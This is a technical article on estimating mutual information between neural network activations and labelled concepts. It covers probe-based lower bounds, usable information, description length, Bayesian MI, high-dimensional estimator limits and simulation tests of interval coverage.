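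The ordinary bootstrap is safe here because a fixed probe's loss on one input doesn't depend on the other inputs, but the resampled units have to be independent. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model* (2026) studies language models that answer questions about another model's activations. It bootstraps 6,000 answers, 300 for each of 20 secret words. Since all the answers for one word come from the same target model, the paper repeats its comparison of methods, first resampling whole words and then resampling words and prompts together.

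A few confident mistakes can also dominate the mean loss and make the normal approximation unreliable. Restricting the probe's probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99 caps the loss at 4.6 nats, and the bound still holds if the analyst chooses this range before seeing the test data. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a lower limit valid at any sample size, but it lies 0.126 nats below the estimate, compared with 0.022 for the normal approximation.

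All this requires the individual losses, which published studies often leave out. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) gives 95% intervals for its probes' scores, at most 0.05 wide on its English tests. But the scores measure accuracy or ranking, and MI can differ greatly at the same accuracy.

### What a different probe would change

Another training sample or random seed would give a different probe with a different expected loss. The lower limit is still valid, because it holds for any probe chosen without the test data. But the estimate depends on the probe as well as the layer, so another team may get a different value.

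*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) trained 100 probes with different seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. The researchers considered this selection the main source of uncertainty. An ordinary bootstrap of the 100 results keeps choosing the same seed, so they smoothed the results slightly before resampling.

The selection must not use the test set. If 100 probes had the same expected loss and independent errors of 0.0134 nats, the best test result would overestimate the information by about 0.034 nats. Probes that share test inputs have correlated errors, so the actual excess would be smaller.

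The amount of training data can matter more than the seed. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 language models, using between 32 and a million labels. They measured error as the probability that a probe ranks a random negative example above a random positive one, which is 0.5 by chance. With a million labels on true and false statements, the error was 0.18 for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 0.056 for one with 72 billion. The smaller model's probe needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its lowest error, and the larger model's probe needed about 240. Comparing the two models with 1,000 labels would therefore partly measure how quickly each probe learns.

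The type of probe also matters. A probe that read one layer at the last token needed fewer labels to approach its lowest error than one that read every layer at every token, but the second had lower error when labels were plentiful. These ranking errors don't convert into MI, but the MI bound depends on training data and probe type in the same way.

The gap between the bound and the true MI can't be estimated from the probe's own loss. Training stronger probes until the bound stops rising is a sensible check, but the bound may level off because all the probes miss the same structure.

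### The argument over strong probes

If the aim is to estimate MI, the best probe is the one with the lowest held-out loss, however complex it is. Pimentel and colleagues argued for this against a widespread preference for simple probes. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang had warned that a powerful probe might learn the task instead of revealing what the network encodes. Their control task gives each distinct word a fixed random label. A probe can succeed by memorising these labels, because the same words recur in the test data. Hewitt and Liang recommended probes that do much better on the real task than on the control.

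But an activation that identifies a word contains information about that word's label, even if the label was assigned arbitrarily. Pimentel and colleagues therefore see no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding it.

Their argument implies that the activations of BERT, the language model they studied, contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, provided different sentences produce different activations. The same holds for the deterministic networks discussed earlier. This is awkward because a perfect probe would then measure a fact about language and give the same result for any such network.

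Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang by rearranging the bound:

cross-entropy = H(C) − I(T;C) + E[D(T)].

They conclude that a low loss can come from either high MI or a probe that fits well. The equation is correct, but a good fit alone can't produce a low loss, because the loss can't fall below H(C) − I(T;C). Their objection is stronger for comparisons between layers, because the layer with the lower loss may have more information or may only suit the probe better.

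Pimentel and colleagues compared how much information BERT and fastText have about parts of speech in 11 languages. FastText gives each word the same vector in every sentence. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes and selected one using validation data. In theory, BERT has at least as much information as fastText because its activations identify the word. BERT's estimated gain over fastText was 0.16 bits in English, but −0.11 in Tamil and −0.13 in Turkish. The estimate for each model is a lower bound, so the difference between the two can be too high or too low.

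Zhu and Rudzicz also tested whether Hewitt and Liang's criterion and the information gain rank probes similarly. Across more than 10,000 settings, the rank correlation was between 0.09 and 0.16, depending on the language. Correlations this low are poor evidence that the criteria are interchangeable, although Zhu and Rudzicz call the agreement high because accuracy and loss correlate about as weakly.

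Neither criterion establishes that the network uses the information. As *What do your logits know?* (2026) points out, probing measures availability, not causal use.

### Usable information

One way out of the dispute is to make the limits of the probe part of the estimand. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* defines usable information for a chosen family V of probes, such as all linear ones:

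I_V(T→C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C|T),

where H_V(C|T) is the lowest expected loss of any probe in the family, and H_V(C) is the lowest without the activations. The family must include probes that ignore the activations, so usable information is never negative. If the family can also express any constant guess, H_V(C) equals H(C), and usable information can't exceed the MI.

For example, suppose two neurons are each +1 or −1 at random, and the concept is present exactly when they match. Together they carry 1 bit of information about the concept, but a linear probe can't use any of it, because neither neuron alone makes the concept more likely. If the next layer multiplies them, a linear probe on the product can recover the full bit. The usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit, even though the MI is the same in both layers.

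The interval for a held-out loss works here too. Its lower limit applies to usable information as well as to MI, because a trained probe can do no better than the best probe in its family. How close the trained probe comes to the best one is unknown. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that estimates usually assume the trained model is the best in its family, which nobody can guarantee for large networks.

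The original paper also proves an error bound for estimates made on the training data. With probability 1 − 2δ, the error is at most

4R + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ) / n),

where R measures how easily the family fits random noise and B limits the size of the log-probabilities. With probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, 2,000 inputs and 95% confidence, the second term alone is 0.56 nats. Reducing it to the 0.026 of the held-out interval would take about 900,000 inputs. The theorem shows that usable information can be learned from data, but the held-out interval is far more useful in practice.

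*Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) uses a score of this kind to build sets of answers meant to contain the correct one at a stated rate. It applies a language model's own output layer to each layer's activations instead of using a new probe. The stated rate is for the answer sets, not the estimates of information.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include the effort of learning in the measurement. They imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both already have the same probe, the message length is the sum of the probe's losses in bits. Otherwise, Alice must also convey the probe.

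Their online code does this indirectly. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed, and she and Bob train identical probes on them. She uses the probe to encode the next block of labels, and both then retrain on all the labels sent so far. They repeat this with blocks that roughly double in size until Bob has all the labels. A concept that is easy to learn gives a short message because probes trained on few labels already predict well. A second method, the variational code, directly includes the bits needed to specify the probe's weights in the message length, and more precise weights need more bits.

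Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo, an older language model. In its first layer, which represents words without context, a probe was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%). But with the online code, the random labels took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones took 173. Accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight of ten probe settings, while the real labels had the shorter description length in all ten. The order of the layers by description length also stayed the same across five random seeds, whereas the order of the top two layers by accuracy depended on the seed.

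H(C) minus the description length per label is also a lower bound on MI, on average over data sets, but it is looser because the description length includes the extra bits needed to learn the classifier. These bits make the measure informative about how easily the concept can be extracted, and their number depends on the size of the data set. With enough labels, the extra bits per label become negligible and the result approaches the ordinary bound.

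### Bayesian mutual information

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, make the amount of data explicit. They consider an agent that starts with a prior over probes and has seen a data set d of N labelled activations. Bayesian mutual information is

I(T→C | d) = H(C | d) − H(C | T, d).

Both terms are cross-entropies. The first is the agent's expected loss on new inputs when it predicts the label without the activation, and the second is its expected loss when it predicts with the activation. The agent bases its predictions on its beliefs, but the expectation is over the true distribution of outcomes.

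Bayesian MI can be negative if the agent starts with wrong beliefs. Suppose a two-valued neuron is unrelated to a balanced concept, but the agent initially gives a probability of 2/3 to the label that matches the neuron. Its expected loss is 0.693 nats without the neuron and 0.752 with it, so the Bayesian MI is −0.059 nats. As the agent sees more data, it corrects its belief and the Bayesian MI rises towards zero. Under standard conditions, Bayesian MI converges to the true MI if the agent's family of probes includes the true relationship, and to usable information otherwise.

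The data-processing inequality fails for Bayesian MI because processing the activations can reduce how much the agent has to learn. For a linear probe of the correct form, having to estimate d weights from N labels lowers the Bayesian MI by about d/(2N) nats, provided N is much larger than d. Suppose only one neuron in a layer of 768 has information about a concept, and its MI is 0.020 nats. With 10,000 labels, estimating weights for the whole layer lowers the Bayesian MI by 0.038 nats, to about −0.018. Discarding the other 767 neurons raises it to almost 0.020. With a million labels, the two values would be nearly equal.

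Pimentel and Cotterell saw a similar effect when they trained probes on data sets of increasing size, from one example to a full collection of annotated sentences. For grammatical relations between words, the estimates from small data sets were negative for BERT and similar models but positive for fastText's smaller vectors. With more data, the estimates for the larger representations overtook those for fastText in English.

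Bayesian MI can also exceed the true MI if the agent predicts badly without the activations, because a high baseline loss inflates the estimate. Using the concept's prevalence in the test set as the baseline avoids this.

Despite its name, the method doesn't provide a credible interval for MI. Pimentel and Cotterell couldn't compute the posterior over neural probes, so they used the single most probable set of weights, which amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. Each point on their curves is a held-out estimate for one probe and needs its own interval. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) fits Bayesian linear probes between layers to predict whether a language model's answer is correct, so its posteriors don't measure uncertainty about MI either.

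### What the input already gives away

Even a precise estimate can be misleading if simple features of the text predict the concept just as well. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares probe scores with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score achievable from a declared set of simple inputs, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the full input.

Garg applied this to four well-known studies of language models and gave 95% intervals for the floors. One study reported probes that predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with accuracies of 94% to 98%. A classifier that counted short word sequences in the conversations reached 92% to 98%, and every published score for these probes fell within the interval for its floor, so the text explains this result. Another study found that models represent whether a statement is true. Its probes reached 97% when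 trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations. The text does not explain that result, because the text classifier scored 49%, no better than chance.

The corresponding quantity for MI is I(T;C|O), where O is the simple description of the input. An analyst can estimate it by training one probe on O and another on both O and T, then averaging the difference between their losses on each test input. Because both probes use the same test inputs, much of the sampling noise usually cancels, and the interval is narrower than it would be with two separate test sets. But the average is no longer a lower bound, because a poor probe on O makes the layer appear to add more information than it does. The probe on O therefore needs as much tuning as the probe that includes T.

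## How high dimensionality limits the estimates

Nearest-neighbour estimates work well for a single neuron but badly for a whole layer. Suppose we record the example neuron, with means of ±1 and noise of variance 1, together with d − 1 other neurons whose activations are independent standard normal noise. The extra neurons carry no information about the concept, so the MI of the whole vector is still 0.486 bits, and a good estimator would return that value at every d.

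### One informative neuron among 768

The difference between two inputs in each noise neuron is normally distributed with variance 2, so its square has mean 2 and variance 8. If the inputs have the same label, the same is true of the informative neuron, and the squared distance between the inputs over all d neurons has mean 2d and standard deviation √(8d). If the labels differ, the mean increases by only 4.

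With one neuron, the 4 that different labels add to the average squared distance is larger than the standard deviation of 2.8. With 768 neurons, the squared distance averages 1,536 and its standard deviation is about 78, far larger than the 4. Most pairs of inputs are then between 37 and 41 apart, and different labels increase the distance by only 0.05 on average. This tendency of all distances to become nearly equal as the number of coordinates grows is called distance concentration.

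The nearest of 2,000 inputs is typically about 36 away, only 7% closer than an average input. It is closest mainly because it happens to agree in the noise neurons, which are unrelated to its label. The figures below are approximations for 2,000 inputs and a balanced concept, using Ross's estimator with k = 3:

| Neurons recorded | Nearest neighbours with the same label | Average estimate (bits) |
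|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 75% | 0.45 |
| 100 | 62% | 0.28 |
| 768 | 55% | 0.12 |

By chance alone, 50% of neighbours would have the same label.

Collecting more inputs barely helps, since even two million inputs with 768 neurons would raise the estimate only to about 0.17 bits. The drift check would also reveal little of the error. Estimates from ten parts of 200 inputs each would average about 0.09 bits, only 0.03 bits from the full-sample estimate, which is 0.37 bits too low.

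The same failure occurs when a concept is spread thinly over the whole layer, because rotating the activations changes neither the distances nor the true MI, and a suitable rotation gives every neuron means of ±0.036. Correlations between neurons do not necessarily help either. If they confined the same total noise to 20 directions, the standard deviation of the squared distance would rise to about 485, and the 4 that the concept adds to the squared distance would matter even less.

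### How many inputs a grid would need

Abdelaleem and colleagues give a rough argument for how many inputs an estimator needs if it assumes only that the density is smooth. Suppose each of K coordinates has a range of A, and the smallest feature of the density has size a. A grid fine enough to show that feature has (A/a)^K cells, and the sample must contain many more inputs than there are cells. For two vectors, K is the total number of coordinates in both. For a two-valued concept, K is the number of neurons, because the label only doubles the number of cells.

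If the range is four times the size of the smallest feature, a grid needs about a million cells for 10 neurons, about a trillion for 20, and about 10⁴⁶² for 768. In practice, traditional methods reportedly often break down beyond about ten dimensions in total.

This is a worst case, in which the density might vary at scale a in every direction and the analyst knows nothing else about it. A linear probe needs only a few thousand labels to find much of the information in the example, because it assumes that the log-odds of the concept are a weighted sum of the activations. Any method that works on a whole layer needs some assumption of this kind, and the accuracy of its estimate depends on how well the assumption holds.

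### A separate limit for large information

Another well-known limit concerns the size of the MI itself. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered any rule that turns N samples into a lower bound on MI and is right with probability at least 0.99 for every possible distribution. They proved that, for N of 50 or more, the rule's output is at most

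2 ln N + 5 nats

with probability at least 0.96, however large the true MI is.

The proof relies on rare values. If a variable has far more than N² equally rare values, a sample of N seldom contains any of them twice. The sample therefore looks the same whether the number of rare values is a modest multiple of N² or infinite. A bound that is valid for every distribution must allow for the smaller number, which gives an entropy of only about 2 ln N plus a constant.

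The limit is 20.2 nats with 2,000 samples and still 12.8 nats with only 50. Like KSG's ceiling, it matters when estimating the information between a layer and its input, which can be hundreds of bits, but not between a layer and a two-valued concept.

High dimensionality is a separate problem from large MI. The informative neuron among 767 others carries less than half a nat of information about the concept, but nearest-neighbour estimators still miss most of it.

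McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the original MINE paper, which claimed that a polynomial number of samples is enough for an accurate estimate. They suggest estimating mutual information as the difference between two entropies, each estimated from the cross-entropy of a fitted model. In general, this difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound. For a concept label, however, H(C) is easy to estimate, and subtracting the probe's cross-entropy from it gives the probe's lower bound on the mutual information.

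### InfoNCE

*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced InfoNCE, which trains a critic on a multiple-choice task. Take a batch of B pairs (tᵢ, yᵢ). For each activation tᵢ, the critic f scores the true partner yᵢ and the partners of all the other activations in the batch. The estimate is

Î = mean over i of log [e^f(tᵢ, yᵢ) / ((1/B) Σⱼ e^f(tᵢ, yⱼ))].

The InfoNCE estimate equals log B, where B is the batch size, minus the average loss in picking out the true partner. It therefore cannot exceed log B, which is 7 bits for a batch of 128. InfoNCE applies the Donsker-Varadhan bound to each activation separately, and its estimates usually fluctuate less than MINE's.

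Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, argue that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of MI. They show that its best possible value is a different measure of dependence, which is below the MI for any finite batch. Their formula for an upper bound on this value is sometimes too low. With a batch of two and an activation that determines a balanced concept, the best value is exactly 0.5 bits, but the formula gives an upper bound of 0.415 bits. With a batch of 128 and the same concept, the best value is only about 0.006 bits below the true MI, so the objection matters little in practice for concept labels.

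They repair the method by adding a "none of the candidates is the true partner" option to the task. This fixes the scale of the critic's scores, so the analyst can average the log density ratio directly. In their experiments, this version gave the most accurate MI estimates.

For a two-valued label, the critic gives each activation only two scores, one for each label value. The expression inside the InfoNCE logarithm then becomes q(c|t)/p̂(c), where q is a probability for the label given the activation and p̂ is the label's prevalence in the batch. On unseen inputs, InfoNCE is therefore the same as the probe estimate, so studies of how it performs in high dimensions are also informative about probes.

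### A protocol that can report failure

Abdelaleem and colleagues tested InfoNCE and related estimators on pairs of 500-dimensional vectors with a true MI of 4 bits. To make each pair of vectors, they drew ten pairs of correlated normal numbers, then passed the first number of every pair through one fixed, randomly initialised network and the second through another. The ambient dimension (the number of coordinates recorded) is therefore 500, and the latent dimension (the number of coordinates that carry the dependence) is 10.

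As training continues, the estimate on the training data keeps rising past the true value, while the estimate on a separate test batch rises and then collapses. Their protocol uses the test batch to decide when to stop:

1. Train the critic and record both estimates after each pass through the data. Find the pass with the highest test estimate, and keep the training estimate from that pass.
2. Split the data at random into γ equal parts, for each γ from 1 to 10, and repeat step 1 on every part.
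3. The critic turns each vector into a shorter list of numbers before comparing them. Lengthen that list until the estimates stop rising.
4. Fit a quadratic curve to the estimates as a function of γ. If the quadratic coefficient is more than a tenth of the linear one, drop the largest γ and fit again.
5. If this leaves only values of γ up to 5, report that the estimate is unreliable.
6. Otherwise fit a straight line, extend it to γ = 0, which stands for an infinite sample, and report that value with the line's prediction interval.

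The test estimate is too low on average because the critic was fitted to other data. This is the argument for keeping the training estimate, even though machine learning normally reports test results. But the training estimate is biased too. For the earlier linear probe with d weights and N labels, the test estimate is about d/(2N) nats too low, and the training estimate is too high by about the same amount. The extrapolation matters because an error proportional to 1/N lies on a straight line in γ and vanishes at γ = 0. An analyst who wants a guaranteed lower bound should still report the test estimate.

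The protocol also treats variance differently from the subsampling method for nearest neighbours. Abdelaleem and colleagues found that the variance of neural estimates hardly depends on the size of the parts, probably because much of it comes from random starting weights and the path of training. Because the variance does not shrink as 1/N, they take the interval from the scatter around the fitted line.

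With only 256 samples, the protocol gave 4.1 ± 0.2 bits, close to the true value of 4. With 16,384 samples, it gave 3.7 ± 0.1. The second interval is narrower, but its centre is three half-widths below the true value, even though the estimates passed the linearity check. The paper treats modest underestimates as a minor problem because false positives are worse in science. However, an unnoticed bias in either direction makes an uncertainty interval unreliable.

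Other methods did worse on the 16,384 samples:

| Method | Estimate (bits; true value 4) |
|---|---|
| Abdelaleem and colleagues' protocol | 3.7 ± 0.1 |
| GAN-DIME, a critic that estimates the density ratio | 3.51 ± 0.05 |
| KSG, at several values of k | roughly 1 to 2.8 |
| LMI, which compresses each vector separately first | 1.6 |
| MINDE, a diffusion model, in two versions | 131 and 412 |

When the true MI was 8 bits, InfoNCE estimates levelled off near their upper limit of 7 bits. SMILE, which limits the critic's scores to reduce variance, greatly overestimated the MI in large samples. Adding noise to the critic's internal representation and penalising it for storing too much detail corrected the overestimation. The MI between activations and a two-valued concept is much lower than in this test, at most 1 bit.

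The safeguards can also miss a critic that is too small. Abdelaleem and colleagues used critics with 16 units per hidden layer on a standard set of 40 test distributions. For a spiral-shaped distribution in three dimensions with a true MI of 1.02 nats, the estimate was 0.69 ± 0.04. The fit used every γ up to 10 and had low curvature, so the protocol accepted the estimate. A critic with 256 units per layer gave 0.99 ± 0.05. A straight line shows that more data would not change this critic's estimate much, but a better critic might still change it a great deal.

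### What the latent dimension changes

Abdelaleem and colleagues then kept the 500 coordinates and the 4 bits but varied the latent dimension. More latent dimensions mean that each pair of latent numbers carries less of the information. They also derived a minimum sample size for detecting any dependence, under a Gaussian model with I bits spread evenly over K latent pairs. For weak correlations it grows roughly as K²/I. Their full formula gives the thresholds here:

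| Latent dimension | Correlation in each pair | Samples needed for detection | InfoNCE result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | about 1 | close to 4 bits with a few hundred samples |
| 100 | 0.23 | about 550 | only part of the information at about 100,000 |
| 500 | 0.11 | about 18,000 | far below 4 bits at about 100,000 |

The first threshold is too small to mean much in practice, and detecting a dependence takes much less data than measuring it. Still, in these experiments, the latent dimension determined how much data the estimator needed. The estimator worked even with 500 recorded coordinates when the dependence occupied only ten latent dimensions.

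The latent dimension is a useful guide for a concept only when the concept's probability is also a reasonably simple function of the activations. A single number, P(C = 1 | T), captures all the information that a layer has about a two-valued label, so in one sense the latent dimension is always 1. But that number may be a complicated function of the activations. Suppose a concept is present exactly when an even number of 20 neurons are positive, and the neurons' signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. All 20 neurons together determine the label, but any 19 of them give no information about it. A general-purpose learner that isn't given the rule would have to see a large share of the roughly one million (2²⁰) sign patterns to learn it.

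### From synthetic vectors to images

Noisy MNIST is a more realistic test. Each pair consists of a rotated and rescaled image of a handwritten digit and a different image of the same digit on a noisy background. Each image has 784 pixels, and the two share only the identity of the digit, so the true MI is log₂ 10, about 3.3 bits. With 16,384 pairs, the protocol gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, so the true value is about one and a half error bars above the estimate. A kink in the plot suggested that samples of fewer than about 4,000 pairs would give estimates that are too low.

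Mutual information was harder to estimate for noisy colour photographs from the CIFAR data sets, which have 3,072 values each. When Abdelaleem and colleagues trained the whole critic from scratch, the estimates were still rising at about 100,000 samples. When they held a pretrained image network fixed and trained only a small critic on its output, the estimates settled quickly at about 3 bits for ten classes and about 4 bits for a hundred classes, for which the maximum is 6.6 bits.

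A fixed network can only discard information, so by the data-processing inequality, the true MI between its outputs is a lower bound on the MI between the images. This contradicts the paper's interpretation of the settled values as an empirical upper limit on the information in the images. The hundred-class images may share much more than 4 bits. The speed-up is still real, and it is useful to anyone who studies activations, because the network under study has already done much of the compression.

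### A benchmark with no overall winner

Foresti and colleagues compared nearest-neighbour, critic-based and diffusion estimators on two families of tests. The first starts from a dependence with known MI and applies invertible transformations that complicate each variable's own distribution but leave the MI unchanged. Some of these transformations are trained networks that bend simple distributions into moons, circles or S-curves. The second pairs real images so that the MI is known, for example by matching their classes or giving them correlated brightness.

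The bending transformations made every type of estimator less accurate. Nearest-neighbour methods performed best in low dimensions, and diffusion estimators performed best when the MI was very large. With 64 dimensions on each side and a true MI of 128 nats, one diffusion estimator gave about 100 nats for normal variables but only about 50 when each coordinate had a uniform distribution, although the dependence was identical. Diffusion estimators also needed the most data and tended to overestimate MI in small samples.

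Critic-based methods were the most reliable choice for long embeddings, the vectors that an image network produces. These are the absolute errors for pairs of images from ten matched classes, where the true MI was 2.3 nats:

| Estimator | MNIST, 784 pixels | CIFAR-10, 16-number embedding | CIFAR-10, 512-number embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | too slow | 0.00 | too slow |
| MINE | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
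| InfoNCE | too slow | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| MINDE-C (diffusion) | 0.51 | 0.12 | unstable |

The weighted nearest-neighbour estimator of Berrett and colleagues has the best theoretical guarantees, but on the 16-dimensional embeddings it returned zero at every level of MI, so its error always equalled the true value.

The critics failed on uncompressed CIFAR-10 images but were almost perfect on the embeddings. Foresti and colleagues conclude that compressing the data first helps even neural estimators, which in theory should learn to compress it themselves. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of compression, because errors this small are possible only if the embeddings form almost perfectly separate clusters, one for each class. A concept whose activations overlap, like the example neuron's, is harder to handle, and the benchmark doesn't show how well KSG would do on it after compression.

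### Reducing the dimension before estimating

An analyst can reduce a layer's activations to one or a few numbers and then use a method that works in low dimensions. If the analyst fixes the projection before looking at the estimation data, the projection's true MI with the concept is at most the layer's, by the data-processing inequality. The interval then covers the projection's MI, and its lower end is also a conservative lower bound on the layer's MI.

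How much information survives depends on the projection. In the layer with one informative neuron among 768, a typical random direction retains about 0.001 of the 0.486 bits. Principal components are chosen by variance, without using the label. The informative neuron has a total variance of 2, so if ten noise directions had a variance of 5, the first ten components would contain no information about the concept. LMI's result of 1.6 bits out of 4 shows a similar risk for compression that doesn't account for what the two variables share.

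Using the labels to choose a direction works better. In this example the best direction is the true mean difference, which an analyst can estimate from n labelled inputs. The estimated direction keeps a share n/(n + d) of the squared signal. A direction estimated from 1,000 inputs has a true MI of about 0.32 bits, and one estimated from 10,000 has about 0.46. An analyst with 2,000 inputs could use half to find the direction and half to estimate its MI with Ross's method. The result would average about 0.32 bits, compared with 0.12 for Ross's method on all 768 neurons, and would have a meaningful interval.

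Using the same inputs to find the direction and estimate MI inflates the estimate, even when there are more inputs than neurons. If the concept has no relation to any of the 768 neurons, the mean-difference direction computed from all 2,000 inputs still appears to separate the labels in those inputs. The estimated MI along that direction would be about 0.23 bits, while the true MI is zero. Subsampling would produce a narrow interval around the false value if the analyst kept the direction fixed. A permutation test would detect the error only if the analyst recomputed the direction after every shuffle.

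### Assuming that neurons are independent given the concept

Another way to reduce the number of unknowns is to assume that the neurons vary independently among inputs with the same label. *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* makes this assumption for recordings from animals, with each neuron either active or silent. The method estimates each neuron's probability of being active for each stimulus, then multiplies across neurons to get the probability of a whole pattern. It simulates stimuli and patterns from this model and averages the log ratio in the definition of MI. For N neurons and K stimuli, it needs only NK probabilities, rather than one for each of the K × 2^N possible combinations of stimulus and pattern.

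The bias from T observations scales as K(N + 1)/(2T). For a concept with K = 2 values, N = 768 neurons and T = 10,000 inputs, this gives about 0.08 nats. The extrapolation described earlier can largely remove this bias. In a mouse's visual cortex, 63 neurons were enough to halve the uncertainty about which of 32 striped patterns the animal was seeing, and 613 neurons brought the estimated MI to within 1% of its maximum.

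The accuracy of these figures depends on how well the independence assumption holds. The model predicted the correlations between neurons well for the striped patterns, less well for natural images, and poorly for 53 cells in a salamander's retina. The published error bars show how much the estimate varies between randomly chosen groups of neurons, so they don't include this model error.

The assumption makes the estimate too low for the earlier pair of neurons with correlated noise, but it can also make the estimate too high. Suppose a layer contains ten exact copies of the example neuron. The copies add no information, so the true MI is still 0.486 bits, but the model treats them as ten independent observations and gives more than 0.99 bits. Extrapolating to an infinite sample would not fix this, because the model would be just as wrong with unlimited data.

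An analyst can still use the model, with its small number of parameters, as a probe. Scoring its label probabilities on unseen inputs gives a valid lower bound on the mutual information even if the neurons are not independent. With the ten copies, those probabilities would be far too close to 0 or 1, which would make the bound negative. Recalibrating them on separate data would raise the bound to the full 0.486 bits.

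## Testing whether the intervals are calibrated

Calibration depends on the estimator, the sample size and the shape of the data, so an analyst has to test the whole method on data that resemble the real data but have a known MI.

### Measuring coverage

The analyst picks a distribution with a known MI, such as the example neuron with 0.486 bits, and follows these steps:

1. Simulate a data set as large as the real one.
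2. Run the complete method on it, including any choice of k, number of components or probe, and record the interval.
3. Repeat with fresh data, for instance 500 times.
4. Calculate the share of intervals that contain the true MI.

This share is an estimate. If the coverage is q and there are S data sets, its standard error is √(q(1 − q)/S). With 500 data sets and a coverage of 95%, that is about one percentage point, so a calibrated method will usually score between 93% and 97%. With 100 data sets it is 2.2 points, which is still small enough to tell 80% from 95%. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017) reviews 100 simulation studies from a medical statistics journal, 93 of which did not mention this error.

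Some runs may produce no interval. With 200 inputs and a prevalence of 1%, about 86% of data sets have fewer than four inputs with the concept, which is too few for Ross's estimator with k = 3. The remaining 14% have unusually many inputs with the concept, so coverage computed from them alone would be misleading. The analyst should report how often the method fails.

Coverage also needs to be read alongside width. An interval from zero to H(C) always contains the true MI and is useless.

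### Narrow intervals around the wrong value

Suppose an estimator averages 0.06 bits below the true MI, and its standard error of 0.02 bits is correct. A nominal 95% interval extends 0.039 bits to either side of the estimate. It contains the true MI only if the estimate is more than 0.021 bits, or 1.04 standard errors, above its average, which happens about 15% of the time.

The analyst can check whether bias or interval width is causing the poor coverage by counting how many intervals contain the average estimate instead of the true MI. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* introduces this measure as bias-eliminated coverage. In the example it is 95%, so the intervals are the right width and the poor coverage is due entirely to bias. If the estimator were unbiased but its intervals were half as wide as they should be, coverage and bias-eliminated coverage would both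 be about 67%.

Whether more data improves coverage depends on how fast the bias shrinks as the number of inputs, n, grows. With ten times as many inputs, coverage in the example rises from 15% to 84% if the bias is proportional to 1/n, but stays at 15% if it is proportional to 1/√n. A coverage test should therefore include several sample sizes.

The test should also include data with several different distributions. *Estimation and Confidence Intervals for Mutual Information* (Grigorenko and Grigorenko, 2024) compared intervals from various estimators on normal and non-normal pairs of variables. For non-normal data, the intervals were generally wider and narrowed more slowly as the sample grew. In some cases the bias was so strong that the interval missed the true value. Good coverage on normal data is therefore weak evidence of good coverage for a neuron whose activations include many exact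 zeros or have a long tail.

### Planting labels on real activations

An analyst can avoid guessing the distribution of the activations by using real activations and generating only the labels. The analyst collects a large pool of activation vectors from the network and chooses a function p(t), the probability that an artificial concept is present at activation t. The analyst then labels each vector at random, marking the concept as present with probability p(t).

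Because the analyst chose the rule, the MI over the pool is known exactly:

I(T;C) = h(mean of p(t)) − mean of h(p(t)),

where h(p) is the entropy of a two-valued label with probability p. The first term is H(C) and the second is H(C|T). For example, if a pool has four vectors with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, the mean is 0.5 and the first term is 1 bit. The four entropies are 0.469, 0.722, 0.722 and 0.469 bits, which average 0.595. The MI is 0.405 bits. The calculation is the same for a vector of 768 neurons, and nobody has to estimate a density.

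To measure coverage, the analyst repeatedly draws a sample of vectors from the pool, draws fresh labels for them and builds an interval. Sampling without replacement avoids ties, which nearest-neighbour estimators handle badly, but the pool then has to be much larger than the sample. If every data set used the whole pool, only the labels would vary, and an interval that also allows for variation in the inputs would seem too wide. With 2,000 vectors from a pool of 50,000, the finite pool reduces the scatter of the estimates by at most 2%.

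Several mistakes can make the test too easy or change what it measures:

- The estimator must not receive anything that only the simulator knows, such as the planted direction or the exact prevalence.
- Forcing every data set to have the same number of positive labels removes some of the natural variation, unless the real study also fixed that number.
- If the pool contains many tokens from each document, independent labels for the tokens hide the dependence in the real data. Using one token per document is simplest.
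- To test an estimator for a single neuron, p(t) should depend on that neuron alone. Otherwise the formula gives the information in the whole vector, which can be higher than the neuron's.

### Strength, prevalence and relevant coordinates

A convenient rule is the logistic curve

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bs))),

where s is a score computed from the activations, such as one neuron's activation, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The slope b sets the strength of the relationship. If the score is normally distributed and a = 0, the MI is:

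| Slope b | MI (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.041 |
| 1 | 0.135 |
| 2 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.580 |

Real scores are rarely normal, so the analyst computes the MI from the pool and adjusts the slope b until the MI reaches the desired value. It also helps to test a slope of zero, where the true MI is zero, because some intervals, such as those from a Dirichlet posterior on binned data, can never contain zero.

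The constant a sets the prevalence. With a slope of 2, lowering a to about −6.4 makes the concept present in 1% of inputs, and the MI falls to about 0.024 bits. A sample of 2,000 then has only about 20 positive cases, so coverage may differ considerably from coverage for a balanced concept.

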